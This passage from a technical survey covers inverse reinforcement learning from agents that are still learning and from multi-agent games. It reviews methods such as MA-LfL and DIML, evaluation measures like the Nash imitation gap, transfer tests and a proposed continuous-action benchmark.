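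An analyst who also recorded the old habits can avoid this mistake. Against a partner who goes right 10% of the time, going left gives a clean pass 90% of the time and going right gives one 10% of the time. If a clean pass is worth $R$, going left is better by $0.8R$ on average. Walker 1's new odds of going left are about 24.5 to 1. The logarithm of these odds is 3.2, and setting $0.8R = 3.2$ gives $R = 4$. The analyst can therefore infer the reward from the change in behaviour, even though that change left both walkers worse off.

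Learners also visit situations that experts avoid. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) gives the example of a driver practising on a new circuit, who gets into dangerous situations that recordings of a skilled driver would never contain.

### One agent and two successive policies

Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, introduced this problem for a single agent. They assume that the agent learns by soft policy improvement. It first works out what each action is worth under its old policy, then switches to a new policy that favours the better actions:

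$$\pi^{\text{new}}(u\mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q^{\text{old}}(s,u)/\tau\big)}{Z^{\text{old}}(s)}.$$

Here $Q^{\text{old}}(s,u)$ is the expected future reward of taking $u$ now and then following the old policy, including the entropy bonus. Jacq and colleagues prove that an analyst who knows both policies, the dynamics and the noise level can compute a reward that explains the change:

$$\hat r(s,u) = \tau\log\pi^{\text{new}}(u\mid s) + \gamma\tau\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s')\,\big\|\,\pi^{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid s')\big)\Big],$$

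where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The proof starts from the update rule, under which $\tau\log\pi^{\text{new}}$ equals $Q^{\text{old}}$ up to a term that depends only on the state. The analyst can therefore use $\tau\log\pi^{\text{new}}$ in place of the old action values and subtract the discounted value of the next state under the old policy to get the reward. That value is the average of $\tau\log\pi^{\text{new}}$ under the old policy plus that policy's entropy bonus, which sum to $-\tau D_{\text{KL}}$.

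The recovered reward can differ from the true reward by a shaping term, $f(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[f(s')]$, which doesn't change the best policy. Once the agent's policy stops changing, the divergence is zero and the formula reduces to the usual maximum-entropy answer, $\tau\log\pi$. For a lone agent, observing one policy improvement therefore leaves the reward as ambiguous as observing the final policy would, but the analyst doesn't have to wait for the agent to finish learning.

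In a small grid world, Jacq and colleagues gave their method two exact policies, the better of which scored 0.72. An agent trained on the recovered reward scored 5.68, the maximum possible. They also tested the method on simulated robots with continuous actions, using only 2,048 recorded steps from each stage of learning. On a scale where the first observed policy scores 0 and the last scores 1, agents trained on the inferred rewards scored 1.54, 1.40 and 1.53 on three robots. On a fourth, a one-legged hopper, the agent scored −0.99. Jacq and colleagues suspect that the hopper fell so often early in training that the method inferred a reward for falling.

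### Multi-Agent Learning from Learners

Caliskan, Chini and Maghsudi (2023), in *Multi-Agent Learning from Learners*, extend the method to general-sum Markov games. Their version, MA-LfL, assumes that the agents learn in rounds:

1. All agents keep their policies fixed for a number of episodes.
2. Each agent $i$ uses these episodes to estimate $\bar Q_i(s,u_i)$, the value of its own actions averaged over the others' current policies.
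3. All agents switch at the same moment to new policies proportional to $\exp(\bar Q_i/\tau)$.

A lone agent can't do worse after such a step. With several agents, this is guaranteed only if the others keep their policies fixed. It can fail when all the agents change policies at once, as in the example of the two walkers in the corridor. MA-LfL still works in that case because it relies on how the agents choose their new policies, not on whether those policies are better.

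While the others' policies are fixed, agent $i$ faces an ordinary single-agent problem, so the earlier formula applies with an average over the others' actions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{u_{-i}}\big[r_i(s,u_i,u_{-i}) + \text{shaping}\big] = \tau\log\pi_i^{\text{new}}(u_i\mid s) + \gamma\tau\,\mathbb{E}_{u_{-i},\,s'}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_i^{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s')\,\big\|\,\pi_i^{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid s')\big)\Big].$$

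The other agents' actions $u_{-i}$ come from their old policies, so one round reveals only the reward averaged over those actions. Equilibrium behaviour has the same limitation. But the others behave differently in the next round, which gives a new average without swapping partners.

The algorithm estimates every agent's policy in each round by maximum likelihood, then computes the right-hand side of the equation for each pair of successive policies. It fits one reward function per agent to all these values by least squares, with a separate shaping term for each round. Agents can also run the algorithm on one another while they learn, and check their estimates by predicting each other's next policies.

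The last step, as printed, has a weakness because it compares the candidate reward for each recorded joint action with a value already averaged over the others' actions. Suppose a stag hunter's partner hunts stag half the time. The hunter's average reward for hunting stag is then 1.5, so the fit pulls both of the hunter's rewards for stag towards 1.5, although the true reward is 3 when the partner also hunts stag and 0 when the partner does not. More rounds only partly correct this. Averaging the candidate reward over the others' estimated policies before the comparison fixes it.

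This weakness matters less in the tests, where the rewards depend on the agents' positions, which are part of the state. Two agents start in one corner of a 3-by-3 grid and try to reach the opposite corner. In one version, both are also rewarded for keeping away from each other. In the other, one is rewarded for being close and the other for keeping its distance. The actions are discrete (up, down, left, right or stay), and the dynamics are deterministic and known.

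After ten rounds of learning, the Pearson correlations between inferred and true rewards ranged from 0.42 to 0.59, and the rank correlations from 0.43 to 0.60. Caliskan and colleagues call these correlations high, but in their own baseline, inferred rewards had Pearson correlations of 0.40 and 0.32 even with the true reward of the wrong type, compared with 0.55 and 0.47 for the matching type. Both types of reward include the distance to the goal, so much of the agreement probably comes from that shared part, and less from the part that concerns the other agents.

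### What a continuous version would need

The theorem's algebra also holds for probability densities, and in the example of two people carrying a table, every step has a formula. Suppose both people start with an average shift of zero and learn in rounds, with each person responding to the other's average shift from the previous round.

| Round | Person 1's average shift | Person 2's average shift |
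|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.375 |
| 3 | 0.78 | −0.375 |

In round 2, person 1 responds to an average of 0 with a shift of 0.5, and in round 3 to an average of −0.375 with a shift of 0.78. The slope of the shift against the average is therefore −0.75, which equals $-c/(a+c)$. Together with the variance of 1/8, this gives $a = 1$ and $c = 3$, and the shift of 0.5 then gives person 1's target of 2. At equilibrium, the analyst could not find these values without knowing the target in advance or observing a second partner.

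The inference depends on getting the timing right. If the analyst assumed that person 1 was responding to person 2's average in the same round, the data from round 2 would give $c = 12a$. Real animals and people don't learn in synchronised rounds, so the analyst would have to find out which past behaviour each agent was responding to.

When rewards aren't quadratic, the learners themselves have trouble computing the normaliser. Real learning programs therefore only approximate the assumed update, for example with a Gaussian, so the formula no longer describes them exactly.

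The analyst would also have to estimate each agent's log-density in every round. Caliskan and colleagues prove that if the predicted and actual log-probabilities of the next policy differ by less than $\delta$ everywhere, the error in the averaged reward is below $\tau\delta(1+\gamma)$. This condition fails for Gaussian policies on an unbounded range, because any error in the mean makes the log-densities differ without limit in the tails. Another of their bounds grows with the number of actions.

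Caliskan and colleagues suggest trying MA-LfL on agents that learn by proximal policy optimisation, a policy-gradient method that handles continuous actions and keeps the policy fixed while gathering each batch of data. Jacq and colleagues' simulated robots learned this way, which is encouraging, but each robot learned alone.

### Inferring a shared payoff rule

The rules of a road toll or an advertising auction determine how each participant's payoff depends on what everyone does. An and Du (2026) try to infer such rules from the actions of agents that are learning to respond to them. Their method, Differentiable Inverse Mechanism Learning (*DIML*), is meant to estimate one function $M$ that maps the joint action to every agent's payoff, which describes the incentives agents face rather than their private preferences.

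DIML assumes that each agent keeps a score for every action. After each step, the agent updates all its scores using what each action would have earned against the others' latest actions:

$$q_{i,t+1}(u_i) = (1-\eta)\,q_{i,t}(u_i) + \eta\,M_i(u_i, u_{-i,t}).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ determines how quickly old experience loses its influence on the agent's scores $q_i$. The agent chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $\exp(q_i/\tau)$, apart from occasional random exploration. For a candidate $M$, the analyst can calculate all the scores and, from them, the probability of every recorded action. DIML represents $M$ by a neural network and adjusts it by gradient ascent on the likelihood of the recorded actions, differentiating through the whole learning process.

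Because the agents respond to each other's actual actions, the analyst can learn more than just an average. Suppose a stag hunter with unit noise remembers only the last round ($\eta = 1$). The hunter hunts stag 95% of the time after the partner hunted stag, and 27% of the time after the partner hunted hare. The log odds of hunting stag are then 3 and −1, which are the hunter's gain from hunting stag when the partner does and the loss when the partner hunts hare. Equilibrium play between two equally noisy hunters could not separate these two values.

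An and Du prove that such choices determine the differences between an agent's payoffs for each combination of the others' actions. Their proof covers a simpler model, in which agents have no memory and respond to the others' current actions. Each combination must also occur in the data, so much of $M$ stays unknown when agents converge quickly.

In simulations with four learning agents and a randomly generated payoff rule, DIML recovered the payoff differences better than a method that fits a separate number for every joint action. With three agents facing a congestion charge or sharing a public good, a model with the correct economic formula did best, and DIML came close. In games with 40 to 300 agents, where payoffs depended only on an agent's own action and how many agents chose each option, DIML's error in the payoff differences stayed very small, but its predictions of the group's behaviour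 under changed learning settings got worse as the group grew.

All these games had between 5 and 40 actions per agent. DIML evaluates $M$ for every alternative action of every agent at every step, which is impossible when actions are continuous. An and Du mention sampling the alternatives or using gradients instead, but they test neither.

### Guessing how the agents learn

MA-LfL and DIML both require a known update rule. Jacq and colleagues tested how much this requirement matters for a single agent by applying their method to learners that used other rules. They also set the noise level to 0.7 instead of the true 0.3, although this alone only rescales the inferred reward. They gave the method 1,000 steps from each stage of learning.

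| How the learner improved | Stages observed | Learner's best score | Score of agent trained on inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy iteration, as assumed | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps towards the best policy | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

Agents trained on the inferred reward outperformed the learner in every case except when the learner used Q-learning. But an inferred reward can score well by producing good behaviour in the same grid, even if it doesn't match the learner's true reward.

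An and Du found that DIML failed when they gave it the wrong learning settings. Their main example of a wrong setting is the noise level. If nothing else was wrong, much of the failure may come from inferring rewards at the wrong scale, which the test counts as an error. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how DIML performs when agents follow a different kind of learning rule.

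Ramponi and colleagues replace soft policy improvement with a rule that many learning programs follow approximately. Under this rule, the agent changes its policy parameters $\theta$ by a small step in the direction that increases its expected reward fastest. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, each step depends linearly on the weights, so the analyst can estimate the weights by least squares. The method can also estimate unknown learning rates. They prove an error bound for a single agent with Gaussian policies, so the bound covers continuous actions.

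Suppose both people learn this way with a learning rate of 0.1. Starting from zero, person 1's average shift moves to 0.4, then 0.48, then 0.64, while person 2's moves to 0, then −0.24. An analyst who uses the gradient rule and knows person 1's target finds $c = 3a$ from the first two steps. An analyst who assumes the carriers respond fully in every round, and fits the second and third steps, gets $c = 2a$ and a target of 1.44 instead of 2.

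In the recordings, person 1's average rose from 0.4 to 0.48 although person 2's previous average was zero both times. A full response can't explain this rise, but the analyst would probably miss it because the difference between two averages has a standard error of 0.05 with 100 recorded shifts per round.

### Assuming only that the agent learns

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer about a single learner's rewards without knowing its update rule. The learner has a finite set of actions. Their weakest assumption is that it has no regret in the long run, meaning its average reward approaches that of the best policy.

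Under this assumption, the observer can find good actions by predicting that the learner's latest action is the best one. When there is only one state, the total loss from following these predictions exceeds the learner's regret by at most 1. No method can guarantee learning more than the best action. For example, a learner that always takes the same action has no regret whether that action is worth 1 and the others nothing, or all actions are worth the same. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, for any method, there is a learner for which the error in the estimated rewards never shrinks. The same is true of the error in predicting how a noisy agent with those rewards would behave.

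The second model is a noisy learner whose estimates of its rewards converge to the true ones. The observer counts how often the learner has taken each action and converts the frequencies into rewards with the maximum-entropy formula. Suppose a learner chooses among three headings worth 1, 0 and 0. It picks at random for 100 steps, then chooses according to the true rewards with unit noise. The inferred advantage of the best heading is 0.90 after 1,000 steps and 0.99 after 10,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error goes to zero over time, provided that no action becomes too rare. With several states, the method recovers the long-run value of each action instead of its immediate reward. It is still unproven whether some method can also guarantee accurate predictions of the learner's policy.

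This method ignores the order of the actions, so it doesn't use the learner's improvement as evidence. It relies on the early mistakes becoming a small share of the data. Its guarantee has the probability of the rarest action in the denominator, so the guarantee fails for continuous actions. With several learners, the value of each action changes as the others change, so no learner's estimates can converge until the others' behavior stabilizes.

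An observer can learn more about the agents' rewards by intervening. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025; a different group from the one behind MA-UITD) let an outsider pay several no-regret learners for their actions. The outsider keeps shifting payment away from the actions an agent chooses. In the example with three headings, the average payment for each of the two worthless headings settles at 1 more than for the good one, which shows that the good heading is worth 1 more to the agent. To study one agent among several, the outsider also sends signals and pays the other agents to follow them, so that their behaviour stays steady.

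This method recovers everything about the rewards that affects the agents' choices, but the number of rounds it needs grows at least roughly in proportion to the number of joint actions, so it would be impractical for finely binned continuous actions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also cite *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) for strong impossibility results when the outsider can't pay the agents and doesn't know how they learn. Bergerault and colleagues could learn from a follower without paying it because they assumed that the form of its response was known.

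Economists have relied on low regret for longer, in a setting with far fewer unknowns. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, infer how much advertisers value what they bid for in online auctions. The analyst knows the auction's rules and has to infer only the bidders' valuations. *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2017) adds noise to this approach by treating values that imply lower regret as more likely, instead of choosing only the value with the least regret. In laboratory experiments with people, where the researchers had set the true values, the method was more precise than those based on Nash equilibrium or minimum regret.

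### Few recordings from each stage

When a policy keeps changing, the analyst can record only a little of each version. If the table carriers learn in full rounds and the analyst records 100 shifts per person per round, the estimated slope of −0.75 has a standard error of about 0.17 from rounds 2 and 3, 0.30 from rounds 4 and 5, and 0.53 from rounds 6 and 7. The error grows because the carriers change less each round, so a recording that starts late misses the most informative rounds.

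Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, pool recordings from neighbouring stages of learning. They assume a single agent that learns by policy gradient with a known learning rate. In a 7-by-7 grid with three possible moves, they divided 5,000 episodes into bundles of 15 and estimated one policy per bundle. A new agent trained on the inferred reward scored 57.8, and the original learner scored 57.5. The first 750 episodes were enough to recover the rough shape of the reward.

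A larger bundle contains more data but mixes more policies. For a bundle of $B$ episodes with $T$ steps each, their bound on the squared error of the estimated policy is

$$\frac{4\gamma(B-1)\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + 2\varepsilon^2(B-1)^2 + \frac{4\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{BT},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the most that the policy changes between episodes, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and $\delta$ controls the probability of failure. The first two terms grow with the bundle and the third shrinks. The bound is too loose to guide the choice in their own test. With $\gamma = 0.999$ and $B = 15$, the first term is about 56,000 times $\varepsilon$. A policy that goes from random to nearly optimal in 5,000 episodes must change by at least 0.0001 in some episode, which makes the bound larger than 5, although the squared error can never exceed 1.

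Pooling also makes learners look noisier than they are. If the analyst combines person 1's shifts from rounds 2 and 3, the variance rises from 0.125 to 0.145, and the estimate of $a + c$ falls from 4 to about 3.5. In a group, pooling also mixes several versions of the other agents, so the analyst no longer knows exactly which behaviour each agent was responding to.

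## How to tell whether a reward has been recovered

Papers on this problem measure success in different ways, so their results are hard to compare. Yu and colleagues correlate learned rewards with true ones, Neumeyer and colleagues compare estimated weights with true weights, and Wälchli and colleagues check for milling in their simulated fish. A method can do well on one measure and badly on another, even in a very small game.

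In the table-carrying example, person 1 has a weight of $a = 1$ on missing a target of 2, a weight of $c = 3$ on slanting the table, and a noise level of 1. The table gives scores for four rewards that an analyst might infer for person 1. The correlation is between the inferred and true rewards, over shifts at equilibrium. The log-likelihood is the average log-density of new shifts by person 1. The last two columns give person 1's average loss, measured by the true reward, from following the inferred reward instead, first with the original partner and then with a new one. The original partner shifts by −0.86 on average, and the new one by zero.

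| Inferred reward | Correlation | Log-likelihood | Loss, original partner | Loss, new partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true reward | 1.00 | −0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| The true reward plus $5u_2$ | 0.30 | −0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| $a = 4$, $c = 0$, target 8/7 | 0.54 | −0.38 | 0 | 1.65 |
| $a = 0.5$, $c = 1.5$, target 2 | 1.00 | −0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Comparing the inferred weights with the known true weights is the most direct measure, but it works only if both rewards use the same features, which rules out most neural networks. It also doesn't show whether an error matters. In one of Neumeyer and colleagues' tests, a weight was 37% too high, yet the inferred rewards predicted new behaviour almost as well as the true ones.

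Correlation works for any form of reward, but harmless differences can lower it. The extra term in the second reward depends only on person 2's shift, so it never affects person 1's choices. Yet the second reward has a lower correlation than the third, which does not depend on the table at all. Correlation is also unaffected by the reward's scale, so the fourth reward gets a perfect score although it makes person 1 twice as variable.

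The likelihood of held-out behaviour can be computed without knowing the true reward, so it also works for animals and people, but it can't distinguish between the first three rewards. Log-likelihoods from different datasets aren't comparable because they depend on the units of measurement. Measuring the same shifts in units a tenth of the size lowers the log-likelihood by 2.3 per shift.

Analysts compare the imitating policy's return, which is the average true reward it earns, with the experts' return. Like likelihood, this comparison does not reveal the error in the third reward until the partner changes.

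### The gain from deviating

The Nash imitation gap measures how much any agent could gain if it alone abandoned the learned policies. Freihaut and Ramponi define it for learned policies $\hat\pi$ as

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat\pi) = \max_i \max_{\pi_i}\Big[V_i(\pi_i, \hat\pi_{-i}) - V_i(\hat\pi)\Big],$$

where $V_i$ is agent $i$'s expected return under the true reward. The gap is zero exactly when the learned policies are a Nash equilibrium.

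The return can match perfectly while this gap is large. Suppose two drivers travel side by side for ten time steps, and each earns 1 per step. In the first step, driver 1 can start to cut in, and driver 2 then either holds position or gives way for the other nine steps. If driver 2 holds position, driver 1 earns nothing and driver 2 earns 0.5 per step. If driver 2 gives way, driver 1 earns 2 per step and driver 2 earns nothing. An expert driver 2 would hold position, so an expert driver 1 never cuts in, and the recordings don't show how driver 2 would respond. Suppose the imitating driver 2 gives way.

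| Driver 1's total reward | Stays in lane | Cuts in |
|---|---|---|
| With the expert driver 2 | 10 | 1 |
| With the imitating driver 2 | 10 | 19 |

The imitators reproduce every recorded action and earn the experts' return, but driver 1 could gain 9 by cutting in. With 100 steps, the gain would be 99. An inferred reward can cause the same problem. A reward that makes driver 2 prefer to give way fits the recordings as long as driver 1's inferred reward makes cutting in unattractive.

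In *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) study a coordinator, such as a navigation app, that learns from recordings of an expert which actions to recommend. The value gap is the difference between the learner's and the expert's returns when everyone follows the recommendations. The regret gap is the difference in their regret, which is the most that any user could gain by ignoring the recommendations. The two gaps are equivalent for a single agent, but with several agents the regret gap also depends on what the expert would have recommended in states reached only when someone deviates. The paper proves that a learner can therefore match the expert's frequency of every state and joint action and still differ in regret.

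This removes a known advantage of inverse reinforcement learning. If $\varepsilon$ is the imitation error and $H$ the number of steps, the bound on the value gap grows with $\varepsilon H^2$ for copying actions but only with $\varepsilon H$ for inferring a reward and training on it in the environment. For the regret gap, both bounds grow with

$$\frac{\varepsilon\, u H}{\beta},$$

where $u$ limits the cost of a single deviation and $\beta$ is the smallest frequency with which the expert visits any state. Two walkers on a grid with 100 million states have a $\beta$ of at most $10^{-8}$, so the bound is useless there. Tang and colleagues remove $\beta$ from the bound in two ways. One algorithm gives more weight to recordings of states that deviating agents would reach, though it still needs the expert to visit every state. The other asks the expert what to do in those states. They leave practical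 versions of both to future work.

Regret has to be compared with the experts' own regret, which isn't zero when the experts are noisy. In the table-carrying example, each person could gain 0.5 by always making the best shift instead of a random one near it, so even a perfect copy of their behaviour has a Nash imitation gap of 0.5.

The gap also assumes that the other agents don't react to a deviation. In their work on leaders and followers, Bergerault and colleagues consider the gap unsuitable for partners who adapt. At the noiseless equilibrium, neither carrier gains by changing their movement if the other's stays the same. But if person 2 commits to moving only 0.32 to the left instead of 0.86, person 1 responds by moving 0.74 to the right instead of 1.14. Person 2 then gains 0.35 because person 1 does more to keep the table straight.

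### When matching behaviour is enough

*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) shows that if the experts visit every state, exactly matching their frequencies of states and joint actions recovers their equilibrium, which makes the Nash gap zero. Matching only the frequencies of states isn't enough. In a three-state game where two agents share a reward, the experts average 2/3 per step. Another pair of policies visits each state as often as the experts do but earns −1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, this pair's Nash gap is at least 167. Measures such as the rotation of a fish school also describe only states, so they could miss a difference of this kind.

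The same paper finds that copying is safer when each expert's action is best no matter what the others do, because a small copying error then guarantees a small gap. But this condition fails in most of the interactions that make the inverse problem hard, such as avoiding a collision.

The bounds above treat each state separately, whereas a neural network can apply what it learns in one state to similar ones. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) analyses when this helps. It describes states and actions by a list of features and defines a coefficient that measures how well the recorded features cover those a deviating agent would produce. The number of recordings needed grows with the square of this coefficient. In a race between two agents on a 3-by-3 grid, copying with two hand-designed sets of features fitted the recordings perfectly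 but left a Nash gap. With features from a linear neural network, the gap shrank to zero.

Good features are hard to find in advance, so they also propose an algorithm that explores possible deviations and asks the expert how to respond. The number of questions depends on the number of features rather than states, and only logarithmically on the number of actions. They tested a neural-network version in the board game Connect4, where the first player can force a win. Against an approximately optimal opponent, policies trained with it won 21% of games, while policies that copied recordings won none. Against the noisiest opponent, the algorithm's policies won 97% and the copying policies won 54%.

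These results concern imitation with discrete actions, not reward inference. The algorithm also needs an expert it can query, so it can't be used with only a film of mice. But the gap matters just as much for policies trained on an inferred reward.

Computing the gap exactly requires finding the best possible deviation. Viano and colleagues call this intractable in Connect4, and it is usually intractable with continuous actions too. Searching for a better response to fixed copies of the other agents gives only a lower bound on the gap, so a weak search makes the learned policies look harder to exploit than they are.

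### Does the inferred game have the same structure?

Fu and colleagues used this kind of estimate to test their player-by-player method in *Keep-Away*, a game with continuous actions in which an adversary tries to push an agent away from a landmark. The estimated regret was 0.067 for their policies, 0.011 for the experts and 41.3 for random policies. They consider their method roughly equivalent to behavioural cloning and MA-GAIL, whose regrets were 0.032 and 0.033.

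The returns are less reassuring, since the agent averaged −6.50 with the paper's method and −3.84 with the experts. Low regret doesn't guarantee the right return, because a game can have several equilibria with different payoffs. The search may also have missed better deviations, since it used gradient descent from the learned policy.

Fu and colleagues show more clearly what regret can miss in the game of chicken, where two drivers approach an intersection. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 1 and the other loses 1. If both go straight, each loses 10. In the recordings, driver 1 always swerves and driver 2 always goes straight. The method inferred these rewards:

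| Driver | Swerve | Go straight |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 | 0.255 | −0.245 |
| Driver 2 | −0.233 | 0.267 |

These rewards reproduce the recorded behaviour with zero regret, but they don't depend on what the other driver does. They remove both the conflict and the equilibrium in which the drivers swap roles. If driver 2 started to swerve, driver 1 would keep swerving under the inferred reward, whereas the real driver 1 would go straight.

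To capture this failure, Fu and colleagues define player-agnostic rationality, which requires an agent's best achievable return to be nearly the same under the inferred and true rewards, for every possible behaviour of the other players. As printed, the definition compares only the sizes of these returns. Suppose the true reward is 1 for going left and 0 for going right. A reward that swaps these values passes the test because the best return is still 1, but it predicts the wrong choice. The test also rules out a reward that doubles the true one, even though a perfectly rational agent would act the same under both. A better test would measure how much true reward the agent loses by acting on the inferred reward, as in the last column of the table for person 1.

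### New partners and new dynamics

Transfer is a better test because it puts agents in situations where rewards that fit the same recordings predict different behaviour. For example, Person 1's third inferred reward failed only with the new partner. New dynamics have a similar effect because they change which states the agents reach.

Few researchers have run such a test with several agents and continuous actions. The clearest example is an auction experiment by Fu and colleagues, in which four simulated bidders chose bids from a continuous range. The researchers inferred bidder 1's reward, then lowered the other bidders' average valuations of the item by 1. The table shows bidder 1's average payoff in a first-price auction.

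| Bidder 1's strategy | Original opponents | New opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium with the true reward | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Keep the original strategy | 0.208 | 0.386 |
| Use a reward inferred by a neural network | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Use an inferred valuation | 0.252 | 0.458 |

The neural-network reward did slightly better than the fixed strategy against the original opponents and slightly worse against the new ones, although the fixed strategy's results varied widely. The inferred valuation achieved 99% of the best payoff after the change. That method was given the auction's rules and had to infer only bidder 1's average valuation, so the result supports restricting the reward more than it supports inferring rewards of unknown form. Each auction lasted only one step.

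Other studies tested less demanding changes. Mehr and colleagues changed the starting positions but kept the same agents and dynamics. Song and colleagues changed the ground under their plank-carrying walkers, but MA-GAIL has no reusable reward. Zhang and colleagues evaluated MA-UITD's returns and correlations in the same games its recordings came from.

Single-agent research has gone further in studying how rewards transfer to new settings. Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026), in *ConTraIRL*, learn separate representations of the dynamics and the goal, then test unseen combinations of the two in continuous-control tasks. Their method outperformed earlier ones with a small amount of data from the new tasks. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes how to choose the dynamics under which to record an expert and gives guarantees for any new dynamics.

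Tran, Wan and colleagues (*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) point out that transferring a reward to a new environment requires recordings of many states, because agents there can reach states they rarely visited before. They pool data from agents with different rewards in the same environment, so that one agent's recordings can fill gaps in another's. This requires the rewards to share a simple structure. A group of interacting animals might provide such data, but each animal's environment would also include the others.

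### Evidence without a true reward

When the agents are animals or people, the analyst can't calculate the error in the weights, the correlation, the true return or the Nash gap. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for a representative reward that makes the recorded actions more likely than alternatives, without claiming to find the unique true one.

The most useful remaining evidence is that the inferred reward correctly predicts behaviour after a change. An experimenter can give a mouse a new partner, move a reward zone or stop rewarding a behaviour, and record the prediction before seeing the result. The inferred reward should predict the mouse's response better than behavioural cloning and a single-agent model do. Otherwise, the reward or the model of the other agents has added little.

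Laboratory games with people offer a partial check because the experimenter sets the payments. But a participant who also cares about fairness may have a reward that differs from the payment, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the method failed.

Brain recordings could provide further evidence. Zhang and colleagues suggest using inferred rewards, and the values and prediction errors they imply, to analyse neural activity during each trial. This analysis is most informative if the activity follows the inferred reward more closely than it follows position, speed or distance to the partner. Otherwise, a brain region that tracks location could appear to confirm a reward that depends on location.

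An analyst can also simulate behaviour from the inferred reward and apply the same method to the simulated data. If the method doesn't recover that reward, its estimate from the real recordings is unreliable. Success is weaker evidence that the estimate is reliable, because the simulated agents follow the method's assumptions and real agents may not.

### A shared continuous-action benchmark

A benchmark would need games that separate the main difficulties:

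- A linear-quadratic game would have an exact answer and would expose errors in the code.
- A collision game would add policies with two peaks and several equilibria.
- A game with sudden contact would test methods that rely on derivatives.

Each game should come in versions with different numbers of agents and action dimensions, because results from two agents moving in a plane are little evidence of how well a method would handle 20 agents or seven joints.

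The demonstrations should come from several kinds of agents, including noisy equilibrium players, agents under a single controller and agents that are still learning. Researchers would then see how much worse a method performs when its assumption about the agents is wrong. Most current tests use data generated to match or nearly match the method's own assumption.

Every game would also need partners and dynamics that the method never sees during training. The organisers should keep some agents out of the training data, because dividing recordings at random can put the same pair in both the training and test sets. Some training sets should include several partners for each agent and others only one, to show how much the extra partners help.

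The benchmark should report likelihood, return, the Nash gap and the loss after transfer, alongside the experts' own scores. It should use the same search for profitable deviations, with the same computing budget, for every method, since a more thorough search finds larger gaps. Any correlation should leave out differences that can't affect behaviour, such as the $5u_2$ term in person 1's reward.

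Offline methods need their own category, with fixed recordings and no simulator. In the other categories, researchers should report how many simulated steps they used, including those used to choose settings. Behavioural cloning and a single-agent method applied to each agent in turn would provide simple baselines. At least one dataset of real animals or people should include planned changes of partner.
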